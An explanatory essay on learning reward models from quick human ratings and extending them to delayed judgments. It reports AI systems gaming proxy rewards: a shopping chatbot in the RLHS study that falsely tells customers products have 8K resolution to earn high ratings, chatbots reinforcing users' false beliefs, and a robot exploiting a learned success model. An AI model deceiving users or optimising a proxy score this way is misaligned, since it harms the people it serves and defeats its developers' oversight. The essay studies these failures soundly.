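# Extrapolating learned models of immediate human feedback to delayed evaluations

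## Learning a reward from human feedback

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgments. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. People typically give these judgments within seconds or minutes. But developers often care about a judgment that nobody could give so soon, because it depends on how things turn out.

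In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on customers' end-of-chat ratings. In one example, a customer asks for a television with 8K resolution. None of the three sets on offer has it, but the chatbot claims that two do. The customer, who cannot see the product data, gives the chat a high rating, but would rate it quite differently after the television arrived. The researchers also computed what the customer really gained: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. As training went on, the ratings rose while the real gain fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. A language model played the customers in these training runs, so the result is evidence of what such training can do, but it doesn't measure how often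 chatbots mislead real shoppers.

The end-of-chat rating is *immediate feedback*, a person's judgment of an output at once or within minutes, before its consequences are known. The rating after delivery is a *delayed evaluation*, a judgment of the same output after more thought, more evidence or both. Developers can collect immediate feedback in bulk but delayed evaluations only in small amounts. Can a model of the immediate judgment be extended to predict the delayed one? If it can, we still need to know whether a system can safely train against the prediction, and why we should expect this approach to be easier than teaching the system the desired behaviour directly.

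### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the actions it tries. The system chooses its outputs or actions using a rule called a *policy*. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. Each action receives a *reward*, a number rating how good that one step was, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that received higher rewards.

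An action can look good now and do damage later, so the algorithm tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step on. In this sum, a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the television customer's good mood at the end of the chat is worth +1 and the disappointment ten steps later is worth −2. With γ = 0.99, the return on the false advice is 1 − 2 × 0.904, or about −0.8, so the advice counts as bad. With γ = 0.9, the return is about +0.3. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the return is +1. Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility as this kind of discounted sum of rewards, over a period long enough for the outcome of the purchase to show.

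The *value* of a situation is the return expected, on average, from that situation onwards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that writers on AI alignment also use "value" to mean a moral principle, and that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two senses.

In a video game, the program supplies the reward by keeping score, but nobody has a program that scores advice or poems. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer. For work like this, human preferences substitute for a reward that nobody knows how to write down.

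### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF has three stages: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy on the reward model's scores.

To make a comparison, an evaluator sees two outputs and marks the better one, or calls it a tie. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They chose comparisons over marks out of ten because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

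The *reward model* is a neural network that takes an output and returns a single number, r. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about a human choice, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry had published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference r(A) − r(B). If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers A. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 2 means 88%, and 3 means 95%. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Because a reward model's predictions depend only on differences, adding 100 to every score would not change them, and the score for a single output is meaningful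 only relative to another score.

Fitting penalises the model more when it gave a lower probability to the option the evaluator picked. If the model gives A a 73.1% chance and the evaluator picked A, the penalty is −ln(0.731), or 0.31. If the evaluator picked B, the penalty is −ln(0.269), or 1.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all the comparisons as small as it can. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

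The formula does not depend on when the evaluator chose. A reward model learns to predict the kind of choices it was trained on, whether evaluators made them at the end of the chat or after delivery. The same formula would therefore work for delayed evaluations, but the comparisons needed to train on them are missing.

In the last stage the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This loop runs without human input, so only computing speed limits it, but people still need to keep checking the policy's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues ran all three stages at the same time, showing evaluators clips of the policy's latest behaviour and training the reward model on their answers. When they instead collected every comparison at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points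 but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable signal that training optimises in place of what the designers want, and optimising it hard enough can raise the score without producing what they want.

### The simulated backflip

Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour at an average of under four seconds each, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. They gave the feedback for this experiment themselves, so it is weak evidence of what untrained evaluators would have achieved.

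Their other tests used contractors, who read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, though an author supplied the answers for two of the tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level on human feedback, which the authors thought might be because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

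In some experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a program answered in place of people and always chose the clip with more true reward. On the robotics tasks, training with 1,400 of these answers produced slightly better policies than training with the true reward itself. The paper suggests that the reward model may have begun to give credit for behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. If so, a model of short-range judgments can learn to anticipate later reward a little, even though nobody designed it to.

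Still, a backflip is easy to judge right away. The clip shows a bad landing a second after the jump, and an evaluator who thought about it for another month would hardly change the verdict. Most advice is harder to judge immediately, because its results may take longer to appear and evaluators may change their minds on reflection.

### Why most feedback is immediate

Money is one reason to rely on quick judgments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, worth some $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day-long training run used roughly $25 of computing. Labour therefore cost more than computing even when each judgment took seconds. The team also found that, beyond the shortest clips, evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. If each of the backflip's 900 comparisons had taken four hours, one person would have needed 3,600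 hours, or ninety working weeks.

The table extends that arithmetic. Its first row follows the pace of the backflip experiment, and the durations in the other rows are illustrative.

| Time until the judgment | What the evaluator can go on | Output of one evaluator in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A first impression of a clip or short reply | 36,000 judgments at 4 seconds each |
| Minutes | A careful reading | 480 judgments at 5 minutes each |
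| Hours to days | Checked sources, tested code, a whole project | 10 judgments at 4 hours each |
| Weeks to months | What happened afterwards | Possibly thousands, but only after the wait |

The bottom row differs from the one above it because the main obstacle is delay rather than labour. Studying a project takes four hours of work. Asking a customer three months later whether the television was a good buy takes almost none, since the customer only has to click, but the developer has to wait three months for the answer. A larger budget can pay for more evaluators but can't shorten the wait.

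Waiting also disrupts training, because late feedback describes an outdated policy. Outdated feedback caused the failure in Pong, and developers may replace a policy several times in the three months before its evaluation arrives. Liang and colleagues also note the ethical problem of exposing people to real consequences merely to collect their ratings. As far as they knew, all existing RLHF schemes for advice chatbots relied on users' immediate satisfaction.

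Lambert stresses that people's preferences drift with experience, so some of the difference between a person's first rating and their second may come from a change in the person rather than from better information.

### Longer tasks, later judgments

This mattered less when AI systems did small jobs that a reader could judge at a glance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how the length of the tasks they can complete has grown. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve of each AI model's chance of success against that human time. A model's *time horizon* is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since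 2019.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. That was the limit of what METR could measure, and with the new entry METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already highly uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports it as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the chart sets a low bar, success half the time, and covers only software work.

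METR has since added much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a human about one working week. That figure is third-hand, and models do worse on everyday work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March.

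A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If anything, this makes the evaluator's job harder, because an agent can hand over two days' worth of work long before anyone has had time to study the previous batch.

METR's time-horizon tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answers at once. On other tasks, Lee observes, people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes reinforcement learning as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. It may take months to fully judge such a choice. METR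 also had models design new evaluations for its staff to judge. The staff considered none of them useful, although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

### Two rival routes

Predicting delayed evaluations from immediate feedback has two alternatives. One is imitation, which trains the system to reproduce examples of good work. A variant, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the examples and trains the system on that. Christiano and colleagues note that neither method applies directly to behaviour that people cannot easily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Examples are easier to collect for a system that advises television buyers, since honest salespeople exist and someone could write down what they say. For a week-long research project, each example takes an expert a week to produce, and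 imitation does not directly train the system to do better than the expert.

The other is to reinforce directly on delayed evaluations, however few there are. The policy acts, and the delayed evaluation serves as the reward once it arrives. Christiano and colleagues ruled out using human feedback directly as a reward even for judgments that take seconds, because they considered it impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. By their estimate, using a reward model cut the need for human input roughly a thousandfold. Direct reinforcement on delayed evaluations gives up that saving, and each judgment takes far longer to obtain. But the system trains on the judgment its designers want it to do well on, rather than on a prediction of that judgment that could be wrong.

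## What counts as a delayed or higher-level evaluation

Let h(x, t) be a person's judgment of output x after time t. For the television customer, h(x, 0) is the high rating they give at the end of the chat, and h(x, 3 months) is the rating they would give three months later, after using the set.

The notation makes it look as if only the clock moves. But a customer who rated the chat and then slept for three months would wake up with no reason to change the rating. What matters is what happens in between, and a fuller notation can list it:

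h(x, t) = J(x, dₜ, eₜ, sₜ)

J is the judgment, d is how much the person has thought about the output, e is the evidence they have, and s is their state, meaning their values, their background beliefs and the sources they trust. Any of d, e and s can change between the first rating and the second. A higher-level evaluation changes x instead, because the person judges a whole project or conversation rather than one answer. The information needed to predict the later judgment depends on which of these has changed.

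### Four changes that "later" can hide

In the simplest case, the evaluator thinks more about the same evidence. For example, a reader might skim a ten-page proof and find it convincing, then work through it for four hours and find a step that doesn't follow. To predict the second judgment, a computer has to find the flaws a careful reader would find and tell which of them the reader would mind. This can be as difficult as checking the proof when the proof is hard, but the computer can start immediately because the error is already on the page.

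A delayed rating can also differ because the rater has learned something new. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people to rate their chatbot conversations twice, about two days apart. One participant, a realtor, had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently emailed the answer to her colleagues. One of them then told her that the policy had been repealed, and she lowered her rating. Nobody could have predicted this from the wording of the answer without knowing about the policy.

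At least that fact already existed, so someone could have looked it up. Whether a television will break down in its first three months is not yet a fact, and the best a predictor can do is average over the possible outcomes o, weighting each by its probability:

predicted h(x, t) = Σ P(o | x) · J(x, dₜ, eₒ, sₜ)

Here eₒ is the evidence the customer will have if outcome o occurs. If the television has an 80% chance of working, and the customer would rate it 5 if it works and 1 if it fails, the predicted rating is 4.2, which no customer will give. The predictor has to forecast whether the television will work as well as how the customer will rate it. Liang and colleagues avoid some of this forecasting by showing evaluators simulated consequences, but the simulation then has to be accurate.

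A judgment can also come out differently because it covers a larger unit. Someone might ask a chatbot to word a message to a romantic interest and get a good one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes some conversations in which users did this 50 to 100 times or more, sending what the chatbot wrote with few changes and coming straight back for the next instruction. A reader could approve of most of the replies one by one and still think that the whole conversation had done the user no good. If X is the conversation made up of replies x₁ to xₙ, h(X, t) need not equal the sum or the average of the separate h(xᵢ, t). A predictor of h(X, t) therefore needs all the replies as input and has to account for how they work together. The evaluation need not be delayed, since somebody could judge the conversation on the day it ends, although reading it all would take time.

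The fourth possibility is that the person has changed. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. They value the forest, but while talking to a chatbot they come to believe, without noticing the shift, that economic needs should override environmental protection. If asked a year later, they may well approve of the conversation. Predicting that rating requires predicting how the person will change, and x is one of the causes of the change. A system can therefore raise h(x, t) either by giving better advice or by turning the user into someone who approves of the advice it gave, and both can produce the same rating.

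People also change for the better. Another participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study said the repeated survey questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more sceptical of its praise.

Real revisions tend to mix these changes. A teaching assistant in the same study raised his ratings of a conversation about a school project and explained that he had had more time to sit with it, but his browsing history showed that he had also consulted several papers. If a dataset recorded only his two ratings, a predictor trained on it would have no direct evidence of whether he changed his mind because of the papers or because he thought more about the same evidence.

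### Do people really change their ratings?

Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected their pairs of ratings with BITE, a browser extension. If a student asks ChatGPT for holiday ideas, BITE classifies the conversation as travel and asks for ratings on a five-point scale. When the student's Gmail later receives an email on the same topic with enough of the same words, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the old prompt and answer again and asks for a second rating. The email is a hint that something has happened, but it doesn't prove that the student acted on the advice.

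Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed. The p-value is the probability of a shift at least that large if people had no real tendency to revise in one direction.

| Quality rated | Ratings changed | Up | Down | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | over 0.1 |
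| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | over 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five averages became less favorable to the chatbot (a higher harmfulness rating is worse), but only the change in trust passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and barely. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 23%.

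The effective sample is also probably smaller than 71. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose. If those 29 changes were independent, the probability of such a one-sided result would be a few in a billion, far below 0.068. The tests therefore probably compare participants rather than conversations, which leaves at most eight data points. Most of the eight participants were students, and 69% of the captured conversations were about homework.

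There was no comparison group either. Someone who first gives a 5 can only repeat it or go lower, so some of the fall could be ordinary variation in how people use a scale. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the revisions reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias. BITE is most useful for showing that researchers can collect paired ratings in everyday life, but its data are far too weak to estimate how often users change their minds.

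Sharma and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but did not question anyone at two different times. Their team, led from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, their term for a conversation's potential to lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its labels were within one severity level of a human's. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

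To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds.

The researchers then picked out cases where the transcript suggested that the harm had happened. Approval was well below average where users had adopted the chatbot's value judgments or acted on its scripts. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the gap between how users see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards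 as a core part of the challenge.

The two groups of ratings come from different conversations with different people, so they don't show that h(x, 0) is high and h(x, t) is low for the same conversations. The low approval after acting also partly results from how the cases were found. The classifier recognised many of them by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. The ratings also leave out users who regretted a message but never came back to say so, and people who click the buttons may not be typical users.

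Raw thumbs data would seem to reward a chatbot for disempowering its users, so in the same study Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model does too. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, drew up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Drawing more responses means optimising harder for the score. With a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially as more responses were drawn. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy. Still, a developer's reward model can be better than raw thumbs data, although in this test it did not discourage the behaviour.

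### When the later judgment is worse

The second judgment can be less wise than the first, though in most of these examples it looks wiser. In a well-known experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the participants held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters gradually raised the temperature to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, but for most people less so. When the participants later had to choose which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one.

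The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus some more, so it was worse when judged moment by moment, yet people remembered it as better. The researchers' explanation was that people remember an experience mostly by its worst and last moments, and that its length matters very little. In the notation above, the evidence e had shrunk, since participants knew less about the trial a few minutes afterward than they had with their hand in the water.

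Few designers would want a system to exploit the way people remember experiences, even though a better memory is arguably worth something to the person who has to live with it. A tutoring program trained on pupils' ratings a week later could learn to end a frustrating lesson with five pleasant minutes and leave the rest as it was. BITE partly addresses this by showing people the original prompt and answer again before they re-rate, so they don't need to rely on memory alone.

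A record helps less when the person has changed. Besides the people who regretted their messages, Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other falsehoods with Claude's encouragement. Users told Claude that it had opened their eyes. Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In the thumbs data, conversations of this kind had above-average approval even after the harm. A developer who waited for the delayed evaluation of these conversations would have collected approval then as well as at the start.

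These are cases of changed beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of changed values in the 1.5 million conversations, but their method depends on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. The person who now favours clearing the forest sees no harm to mention, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that such changes are rare.

Designers could aim instead for J(x, dₜ, eₜ, s₀), the judgment the person would make with all the later thought and evidence but with their original values and trust. Nobody can collect this judgment, because by time t the original evaluator is no longer available, and a stand-in has to guess what they would have thought. Keeping s fixed at s₀ also discards good changes, such as the scepticism that the BITE participant had learned.

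### Which judgment should count

One option is for a system to serve a person's *considered judgment*, the view they would hold after reflection. Christiano (2016), in *Optimizing the news feed*, applied this idea to social media. Feeds normally learn from what users click and scroll through. Christiano proposed asking users in detail what they would want to see on reflection, then training the feed to predict and serve those preferences.

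*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* uses a similar standard: what users would want if they had both more information and more time to deliberate. This standard is hypothetical, because no real user has all the relevant information. A survey answer, or a rating after three months, at best approximates it.

People's behavior doesn't always show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. The paper models a user scrolling through a feed in the same way, as one person with both an impulsive self and a forward-looking self.

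Each item in the feed is worth v on average to the forward-looking self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. But an item also hooks the impulsive self with probability m, and then the user goes on to the next item automatically, whether the forward-looking self wants to or not. The expected session has two parts. For the first 1/(1 − q) items the user gains v − W each time. After that the forward-looking self is done, but the impulsive self carries on for another m/(1 − m) items on average, and each of those costs the user W. Together:

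session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user whose impulsive self is never hooked (m = 0) looks at 5 items on average and gains 10. If the platform makes its content more compulsive and raises m to 5/6, the session doubles to 10 items and the gain falls to 5. If the platform instead keeps m at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9, the session also doubles to 10 items, but the gain rises to 20. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two changes apart. If it keeps raising m past 5/6, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point the user gains nothing from a visit. Beyond that point the forward-looking self stays away altogether, so the platform suddenly loses one of its heaviest users.

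Session length can be misleading even when users aren't watching compulsively. A user who wants to know how to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one short, clear video, but will watch for longer if shown a series of poor ones.

This model is theoretical and includes no data on how often real feeds behave like chips. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, study the question empirically, using surveys, interviews and exercises in which young adults curate their own feeds. They also start from the observation that what drives engagement often differs from what users value.

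Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, so their model can't also be used to argue that those preferences deserve authority. The model also doesn't really involve delay, because the forward-looking self is present from the first item and is merely overruled. Asking users a minute after a session whether they were glad of it might be enough to learn that self's preferences, without waiting three months. The chips example is a good reason to prefer judgments to behaviour, but a much weaker one to prefer late judgments to early ones.

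Both positions also assume that reflection leads to good verdicts. If it reliably did, one could define the target as whatever h(x, t) settles on as t grows. But it might never settle, or it might settle on a bad verdict, or on different verdicts depending on which arguments the person heard first. The conversations about persecution in Sharma and colleagues' study are an example. They ran to 30 or 50 exchanges and more, so the users had time to think. Yet across the conversations with a moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, most users built on what the chatbot had already confirmed, few tested it against reality, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

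Defenders of considered judgment can fairly object that flattery isn't deliberation, because it doesn't give the person more information. But they then have to specify which conditions do count. A person who thinks a decision over alone may reach a different conclusion from one who talks to a friend, a priest or a chatbot, and even a researcher's follow-up questions can change the answer, as they did for the BITE participant. Choosing the conditions is a value judgment that still has to be made even when t is large.

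How much this matters depends on the question. Almost any honest way of checking whether a television has 8K resolution gives the same answer, and a later judgment is better simply because the customer has seen the set. But when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner, one of the subjects people consulted Claude about, the answer may depend on how they think it over. A developer who trains on this second kind of judgment has to choose the conditions before collecting any ratings.

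## The argument that evaluations are easier to extend than behaviour

A developer who wants a system to do well on delayed evaluations could teach it the right behaviour directly, or train a reward model to predict people's later judgments and use that model to train the system. The argument for using a reward model has five premises, which different researchers have defended.

1. Judging an outcome is simpler than producing it.
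2. Immediate judgments already use most of the concepts that later judgments use.
3. The remaining difference is a correction that a few delayed evaluations can teach.
4. Once the time has passed, developers can compare the forecasts with the real evaluations.
5. Training against a score can find behaviour that nobody could have demonstrated.

If all five hold, a developer can fit a reward model to plentiful immediate feedback, correct it with scarce delayed evaluations, and train the policy on the result.

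### Premise 1: judging is simpler than doing

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They considered the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Lecture slides from McGill University list this as a presupposition of the method. That description is fair, because the claim is plausible for many tasks but has not been proved for all of them.

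Suppose a robot on a 10 by 10 grid has to reach one goal cell. The reward function is 1 for that cell and 0 for the rest, so specifying it means naming one cell out of 100, which takes seven yes-or-no questions. A policy written as a list gives a direction (up, down, left or right) for each of the other 99 cells, which takes two questions per cell, or 198 in total. If someone then builds a wall across the grid, the reward function stays the same, but many of the directions have to change.

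The grid exaggerates the difference, though. Without walls, the rule "move along the row to the goal's column, then along the column" replaces the whole list. Even with walls, anyone who has the reward function, a map and enough computing time can work out the policy. The policy therefore contains no information that the reward function and the map lack, but it is harder to get because it requires planning.

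In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) similarly assumed that, for many tasks, people can evaluate outcomes more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. They supported this with an analogy from computer science, the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town once using only existing roads. With 20 towns there are about 60 million billion possible orders, and known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case, but checking a proposed trip takes only 20 look-ups.

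Evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing it. To judge whether "yes" is the right answer to a question, an evaluator has to know the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. Delayed effects are a more serious exception for delayed evaluation. They list these effects, such as those of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, among the things that can make an outcome too hard for unaided people to evaluate. A round trip can be checked using only the map, but someone evaluating the gene has to wait years or make a forecast. Leike and colleagues propose training AI assistants on simpler tasks to help with the evaluation, but leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

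The best evidence that premise 1 applies to language models comes from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which tested two ways of training a policy on the same human comparisons of summaries. The first method directly made the policy more likely to produce the preferred summaries. The second trained a reward model on the comparisons, had the policy write 25 new summaries of each text, and trained the policy on the ones the reward model ranked top and bottom. GPT-4o preferred the second method's summaries to the reference 10 to 12 percentage points more often than it preferred the first method's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data. In theory, adding a reward model shouldn't help, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

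Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so the same data trains a judge better. They tested this on tasks where the judge should be no simpler than the writer. When the summaries were only two words long, which leaves little to plan, the advantage shrank to about one point at most. It disappeared when they replaced the preferences with a score that essentially counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the right order. A judge using that score has to know the reference summary, and a writer that knows it can simply write it out. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out every other explanation, and the preferences were immediate and covered only one kind of task.

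Judging can also be too hard for the model that does the work. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge its own answers to hard-to-verify problems. The model had limited success as a judge, and training on its scores didn't improve the answers. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters for the same small model. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation task, by contrast, a reward model much smaller than the policy ranked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. If judging a task takes a more capable model than doing it, a developer training the most capable model available has no model that can judge its work.

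### Premise 2: the concepts are already there

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) compares human thinking to an algorithm that gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs. After thirty seconds of a video lecture, a student can tell that it is inaudible or off topic, and more study won't change that verdict. Finding a lecture's factual errors may take hours of tracking down sources, but the student already disliked inaccurate lectures before doing any of that work.

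The television customer likewise wanted 8K resolution during the chat and after delivery, and only the evidence changed. A reward model with access to the product data could apply the customer's original standard to facts the customer didn't have.

But a reward model learns whatever predicts the ratings it was trained on. In end-of-chat ratings, a false claim of 8K earns the same high score as a true one, so the ratings don't train the model to distinguish "has what the customer asked for" from "says it has what the customer asked for". The difference becomes apparent only after delivery. Quick judgments can also be uninformative. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that someone in the middle of a long calculation may have no idea what the answer will be.

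The model might learn the missing concept elsewhere in its training. Leike and colleagues suggest that a system able to do a broad range of real-world tasks may have had to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation already. Feedback would then only need to indicate which concept matters, which could take much less data than teaching it from scratch. They also warn that systems that don't generalise as people do may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Even a model with the right concepts would need something more to predict the ratings of people whose values change in the meantime, like the person who comes to approve of clearing the forest.

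### Premise 3: a few delayed labels can teach the rest

The difference between the two judgments can be written as a correction, c:

h(x, t) = h(x, 0) + c(x)

Slow judgments are expensive, so Evans and colleagues propose collecting many fast ones and a few slow ones, and training a model on both to predict the slow ones.

The number of delayed evaluations needed depends on the correction c. Suppose that ratings fall later only when a reply makes an unsupported factual claim. The developer then has to estimate two average corrections, one for replies with such a claim and one for replies without. If individual corrections typically differ from their average by one point, 100 delayed evaluations of each kind give each average a standard error of 0.1, so 200 evaluations are enough. Now suppose that c depends on 20 yes-or-no features of the reply. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount,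 the developer has 21 numbers to estimate, including a baseline. If every combination of features has its own correction, the developer has 2²⁰, or about a million, numbers to estimate. Premise 3 assumes that the real correction is closer to a sum of fixed amounts than to a separate value for every combination.

A correction that is small on average can still be large in the cases that matter most. Evans and colleagues note that machine predictions of slow judgments may be reasonable for most cases but badly wrong for demanding ones, including cases that people pick to fool the algorithm. Training a policy against the predictions effectively searches for such cases. A developer can respond by using the few delayed labels on outputs whose scores have risen fastest or on which several reward models disagree. This makes each label more useful but misses errors that all the models share. Evans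 and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments to test premise 3, but concluded that their dataset had serious limitations.

### Premise 4: time will tell

A developer can record today's forecasts of the three-month ratings and compare them with the real ratings in three months. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, which describes the project Evans and colleagues worked on, aimed to produce calibrated predictions. When a calibrated model gives replies an 80% chance of later approval, people later approve of about 80% of them. With 100 such replies, chance typically moves the observed share by about four percentage points. The comparison would therefore almost certainly reveal the model's error if the true approval rate were 60%, but might miss it if the rate were 75%.

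Developers can ask customers what they thought after three months whether they use imitation or forecast ratings, but the answers are more directly useful for forecasting. The late rating is the correct answer for a model that forecasts ratings, so the developer can train on it straight away. With imitation, a bad rating shows that the advice was poor, but not what the system should have said instead. Developers can also test forecasts on old outputs, including those of people and abandoned systems, as long as the model sees only what was known at the time.

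A model's accuracy on old outputs is weaker evidence of its accuracy on new ones once the policy has changed. As a safeguard, Ought proposes a model that recognises unfamiliar situations and acts conservatively, for example by asking a human for guidance. This is incomplete for delayed evaluations, because the human may not know the answer for three months either.

### Premise 5: a score can lead past the demonstrators

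Leike and colleagues' example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. No human would have recommended the move, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A program that only imitated human players would have been unlikely to find it. The simulated backflip is a more modest example.

However, Go has a clear winner, so a program can play a game to the end and find out whether a strange move worked, while a policy trained on predicted evaluations has only the prediction. Robohub, a robotics site, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a learned model of success as its reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the model gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. The model's training data had not included that kind of failure.

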